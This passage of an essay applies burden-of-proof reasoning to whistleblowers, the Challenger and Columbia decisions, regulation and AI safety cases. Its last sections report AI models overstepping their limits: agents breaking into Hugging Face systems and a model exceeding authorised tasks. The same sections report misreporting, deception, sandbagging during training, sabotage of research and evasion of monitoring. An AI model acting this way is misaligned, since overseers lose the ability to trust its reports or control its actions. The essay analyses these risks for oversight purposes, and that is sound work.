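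They also show that an authority can use unverifiable reports alone to estimate bounds on corruption across the whole system, even when some monitors have reasons to lie. These bounds help the authority decide how many inspectors to hire, but they do not show whether a particular employer is guilty.

### Why courts hesitate over probabilities

All these methods give a judge a probability, and courts are often reluctant to decide a case on a probability alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in 1977. Of 1,000 people watching a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. Nobody issued tickets. The organiser sues a randomly chosen spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case, the organiser normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false, and there is a 50.1% chance that this spectator did not pay. Yet most people think the organiser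 should lose. If the probability were enough, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

One reply is that the probability is lower than 50.1%. An organiser with a good claim could usually offer better evidence, such as a witness at the fence. The court can count the missing evidence against the party that ought to have it, as with the contractors who withheld their safety scores. This reply explains many real cases, but not those where everyone knows that no better evidence exists.

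The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence must have a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. Testimony from a witness who saw a spectator climb the fence would have that connection, but a headcount showing that most of the crowd did not pay has nothing to do with this spectator in particular. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made the related argument in 2012 that if this spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have reported a climb, but the case based on the headcount would be just as strong. They also pointed out that a person who expects the court to hold everyone liable gains nothing by paying at the gate.

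On this view, the antique dealer's verdict is better evidence than the headcount, although it gives a slightly lower probability (49% against 50.1%), because the dealer would probably have accepted the chair if it had been genuine. The same reasoning helps explain why courts accept DNA matches, whose weight also comes from statistics. A sample from someone else would almost certainly not have matched the defendant.

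Others reply that a court should make as few mistakes as possible. At the rodeo, this aim barely favors either verdict, since holding everyone liable produces 499 errors and holding nobody liable produces 501. But if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence, refusing to rely on the headcount would produce 999 errors instead of one.

The objections are strongest when a verdict punishes someone. A regulator deciding whether to inspect a fund, or a company deciding whether to delay a software release, is mainly trying to prevent harm, so a 50.1% chance of a serious flaw would usually be more than enough to justify acting.

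### Paying and protecting people who report

The SEC now pays for tips about many kinds of securities violation, not only the insider trading for which Markopolos could have claimed a reward. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people who volunteer original information receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected, provided that it leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives these approximate figures for years ending in September:

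| Year | Tips | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million |

The number of tips is a poor measure of the number of critics. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two people also sent about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, while everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of those years. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, Jarvis (2026) reports that lawyers who represent whistleblowers say AI is now producing a surge of tips. However, the SEC's total fell slightly in 2026.

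A tip alone carries little weight because sending one can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely to earn an award. The 48 people who received SEC awards in 2025 got an average of about $1.25 million. By the formula for stakes, a tip that takes $100 worth of someone's time is worth sending if the chance of an award is about one in 12,500. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025, but this does little to discourage someone from sending a first weak tip.

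An employee who expects to lose $1 million in earnings for speaking up, whether or not the accusation succeeds, needs an 80% chance of receiving the average award of about $1.25 million to break even. If legal protection cuts the expected loss to $100,000, the employee needs only an 8% chance. Protection therefore leads people to report more real flaws, but it makes each report weaker evidence because people can afford to be less sure before making one. This is a good trade for a judge who can investigate, but much less attractive if the judge can only decide whether to believe the accusation.

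The SEC can investigate, so a tip is valuable if it shows staff where to look. In one case in its 2025 report, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The whistleblower qualified for an award but received nothing, because the SEC had not collected any money when it made its decision. The SEC also reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report, and it notes that evidence can become harder to obtain with time.

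A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company has broken the state's new rules for such developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

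California already protected employees who reported suspected violations of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. SB 53 also covers dangers that may not violate any rule. An employee with good grounds can therefore warn about a flaw that appears only in use, without waiting for the disaster that would prove it. But an engineer who feels that a model is unsafe and cannot say why may struggle to show reasonable cause or a specific danger.

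The protection applies to reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists, although the whistleblowers who did most to expose Wirecard went to a newspaper. Protection for contractors was removed from the bill as it went through the legislature, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

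Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* reports that the company must update the whistleblower monthly on its investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with its directors and officers at least quarterly, except those a report accuses. These rules create a dated record of who received a warning and what they did next, which an investigator could use if the predicted failure happened, but they do not make the warning more likely to be true.

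## Who should carry the burden of proof?

A judge can test a critic, weigh the warning and still not know whether the work is flawed. The outcome then depends on who carries the burden of proof, meaning who loses if neither side can demonstrate its case. A drug company usually has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A furniture maker can usually start selling a new chair without approval, so a critic who thinks the chair is dangerous has to show why.

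Suppose a regulator reviews 100 new products, of which 90 are sound and ten are flawed. The makers can demonstrate that 60 of the sound products are sound, and critics can demonstrate flaws in three of the flawed ones. Neither side can prove its case on the remaining 37, of which 30 are sound and seven are flawed. If critics carry the burden of proof, the regulator approves all 37, including the seven flawed ones. If the makers carry it, the regulator rejects all 37, including the 30 sound ones. Placing the burden on the makers is better when approving a flawed product is more than 30/7, or about 4.3, times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

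The rule also affects how much evidence there is. Makers who have to prove their case may develop better tests. If these tests prove that another 20 of the sound products are sound, the regulator wrongly rejects only ten, and the makers should carry the burden once a missed flaw is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Critics who carry the burden also have reason to look for evidence, but they often lack access to the product.

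### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 because a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching. Their testimony appears in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

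Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside the booster pushed the first ring into place but also bent the joint and opened the gap. Tests suggested that the second ring could act as a backup during the first 0.17 seconds, but after that it might no longer touch the metal, so the first ring had to seal quickly.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought cold would make the rubber ring slower to seal. Cold rubber is harder, and he compared the difference to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The grease around the ring would also be thicker. In the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). When Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards, he found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. The forecast for the Challenger launch was about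 26°F (−3°C).

In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so he would have had to extrapolate from warmer flights. A launch at 75°F (24°C) had also let some gas past a ring, which seemed to contradict his theory. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had let through much more, but his only evidence was the photographs and a few other measurements. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get better data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

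Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, initially recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, also challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company returned to the call and recommended launching.

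Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, the engineers were trying to prove that the booster would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly described the same reversal. NASA's formal rules still required contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready, and Hardy had said that he would respect a refusal. The burden of proof shifted during the conversation, and Lund said he did not realise this until days later.

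The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have met this demand even with perfect foresight. The boosters had six joints of this type, and five of them held. If each joint had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, which is far too high for a launch with seven people on board. But an engineer who predicted that a particular joint would fail would be wrong 95% of the time.

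NASA did not need proof of failure to justify waiting. It had called off the launch the previous day because of high winds, so another short delay would not have been unusual. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a delay of a few days, NASA should have waited if the cold added more than about 0.1% to the chance of losing them. Neither the engineers nor the people arguing for the launch could show whether the added risk was above or below that level.

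### How strong was the engineers' case?

We now know that the seal failed, but the evidence was much less clear that evening. Thiokol's managers acknowledged that they could not show a direct correlation between temperature and damage to the rings. In tests, engineers had cut an eighth of an inch out of a ring and found that it still sealed. A ring had also sealed at 30°F (−1°C) in a test device.

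The limit of 53°F was open to criticism too. It was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and nobody had found that the seals stopped working below it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, opposed the launch but could see why NASA questioned the limit.

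But McDonald also had an argument that did not depend on predicting a failure. He understood that the booster was qualified only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F, and he asked how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that range. Mulloy answered that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this made no sense, because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm for hours even in extreme cold while the seals froze.

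The evidence in favour of launching also had gaps. The tests on damaged rings were done at ordinary temperatures, and the cold tests used a device that was not a real booster joint. Boisjoly's prediction was less certain than hindsight can make it look, but that does not make the decision to launch any better. On the evidence available that night, nobody knew how the seals would behave, and under NASA's usual rule that was a reason to wait.

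A rule like this protects people only if someone enforces it. After a seal failure in 1985, NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and nobody told them about that evening's dispute. The Commission concluded that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

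NASA reversed the burden again in 2003. A piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit to look for damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers needed the photographs to assess the damage, but managers expected them to show first that the photographs were necessary. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven people on board. The engineers in 2003, unlike those in 1986, were asking for evidence that NASA might have been able to get in time.

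### What siding with every alarm would cost

These accidents are a strong reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But some sound work can never meet that burden. Testing can't show in advance that an airliner's software will fail less than once in a billion hours, so a regulator who insisted on such proof would ground every new aircraft, including those with software that reliable.

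Rejecting a product can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose a new infusion pump, if sound, would save 20 lives a year by replacing less reliable pumps. An engineer warns of a hidden fault that would kill 100 people in a year, and a regulator must decide whether to delay approval for a year to investigate. If the chance of the fault is 5%, approving the pump now would lead to five deaths on average, while delaying it would lead to 19 (95% of 20). Delay saves lives on average only if the chance of the fault is above one in six. A regulator who considered only the people the new pump might kill would wrongly delay it at 5%.

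It is hard to find out how often precaution turns out to be a mistake. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases in which governments had regulated a minor or non-existent risk. They searched the science policy literature for alleged false alarms and interviewed experts on regulation and the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious risks without waiting for full proof. They found 88 alleged cases, but only four met their definition of a regulatory false alarm.

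A later chapter on these cases, published by the European Environment Agency, explains that most of the others fell into one of these groups:

- The risk was real.
- The evidence was still inconclusive.
- Someone had raised an alarm but the government had not regulated.
- The dispute was really about replacing one risk with another.

Hansen and colleagues began with cases that someone had already called false alarms, so their figure of four in 88, about 4.5%, is a better measure of how often such complaints are justified than of the share of precautionary rules that prove unnecessary. To estimate that share, researchers would need a sample of all precautionary rules, including those nobody complained about. They would also have trouble counting useful products that companies never developed because they expected a regulator to reject them.

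Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms but objected that Hansen and colleagues had used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as real. If a government bans a chemical and nobody ever establishes whether it was harmful, the ban can look like a success or a mistake, depending on which side has the burden of proof. The study by Hansen and colleagues therefore gives some reason to distrust lists of famous false alarms, but little reason to think that false alarms are rare.

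### Asking an AI developer for a safety case

In some dangerous industries, a company that wants to operate a system has to make a safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer has to supply the argument, and critics can attack any part of it.

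Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps only if the judge rejects arguments that are too fragile or too complicated to trust. A safety case can be too long for a judge to check, and a developer could write an obfuscated one without meaning to. If a safety case depends on 100 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how much a developer would have to establish. The sketch concerns an AI system, slightly more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They worry that the system might sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results. The safety case rests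 on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can.
2. A system that debates this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small in use, because the developers keep training the system on its new work.
4. The company can tolerate that many wrong answers without an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends on solving the obfuscated arguments problem. The sketch's hoped-for solution is prover-estimator debate, which puts the burden on the proponent to find a stable argument. If the proponent can't find one, the system gives no answer, which is safe but useless. The sketch has no way yet to show that the arguments a developer needs would be stable enough, and it leaves that part of the evidence blank.

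The first claim has another gap. A model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy during training so that training does not reinforce it. For example, a critic might know a good counterargument but withhold it because it does not want people to learn about it. Unlike in the other cases, this critic could demonstrate the flaw but chooses not to. The sketch calls for evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards in this way, but says that nobody yet knows how to get it.

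They also propose that, as an extra check, the developers use the final paper only if it passes several separate debates. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate and a sound one has a 95% chance. If the debates are independent, requiring three passes cuts the false paper's chance to 0.1% and the sound paper's to 86%. But if no debater can find the error in a false paper, the paper may pass every debate for that same reason. The developers would then lose some sound papers without much protection against the false one.

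According to the paper, no one could currently make a strong safety case from its sketch. The sketch also covers only settings where a few mistakes would do limited harm. If one wrong action could cause a disaster, retraining the system afterwards would be too late, and the third and fourth claims would need much stronger evidence.

### How OpenAI has divided the burden

OpenAI has recently put more of the burden on its own models, starting with decisions that are easy to reverse. It expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Automated investigators look for signs that a model is trying to steal data or get around its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical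 security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule settles in advance what happens when nobody knows whether an alert is right. It is practical because staff can restart a paused task later. If a needless pause does a hundredth as much harm as letting a real breach continue, pausing is worthwhile whenever more than about one in 100 of the unresolved alerts is real. The rule applies only after an alert, so OpenAI still depends on the monitor to detect breaches. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

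On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A developer following this position could no longer justify a training run on the grounds that nobody had proved it dangerous. But the position leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

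The guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run. They also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. They cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the models. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that the guidelines also provide for written dissents and for approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety. Thiokol's engineers had no comparable way to raise their objections with the officials who made the final launch decision. The post welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

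The same day, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to stop a model from exceeding its permissions while still getting it to work through obstacles.

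OpenAI held the model back because it failed the company's standard for release, and nobody had to prove that it would harm users. The burden of proof stayed on the case for release, whereas NASA had let it shift to those who thought the launch unsafe. But OpenAI's decision was easier than the one about Challenger, because its tests had demonstrated the behaviour, while Boisjoly was predicting a failure under conditions that no shuttle had flown in. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests, but not what it would do if the model passed and an experienced engineer still thought it unsafe.

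Critics disagree about how much a developer should have to guarantee. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that an AI company should train models by reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, however difficult that is. thezvi replies that some risk of interference is acceptable when the damage is limited and the company can pay for it, but not when the damage is unlimited. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, says the company fixes problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, critics at OpenAI have in practice had to wait for a failure before they could prove their case.

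According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough, but it has begun to let outsiders examine some of it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will test claims including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

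A single clear example would refute the second claim, but finding none would not prove it, since the monitoring may have missed an attempt. Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove information that is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot confirm independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
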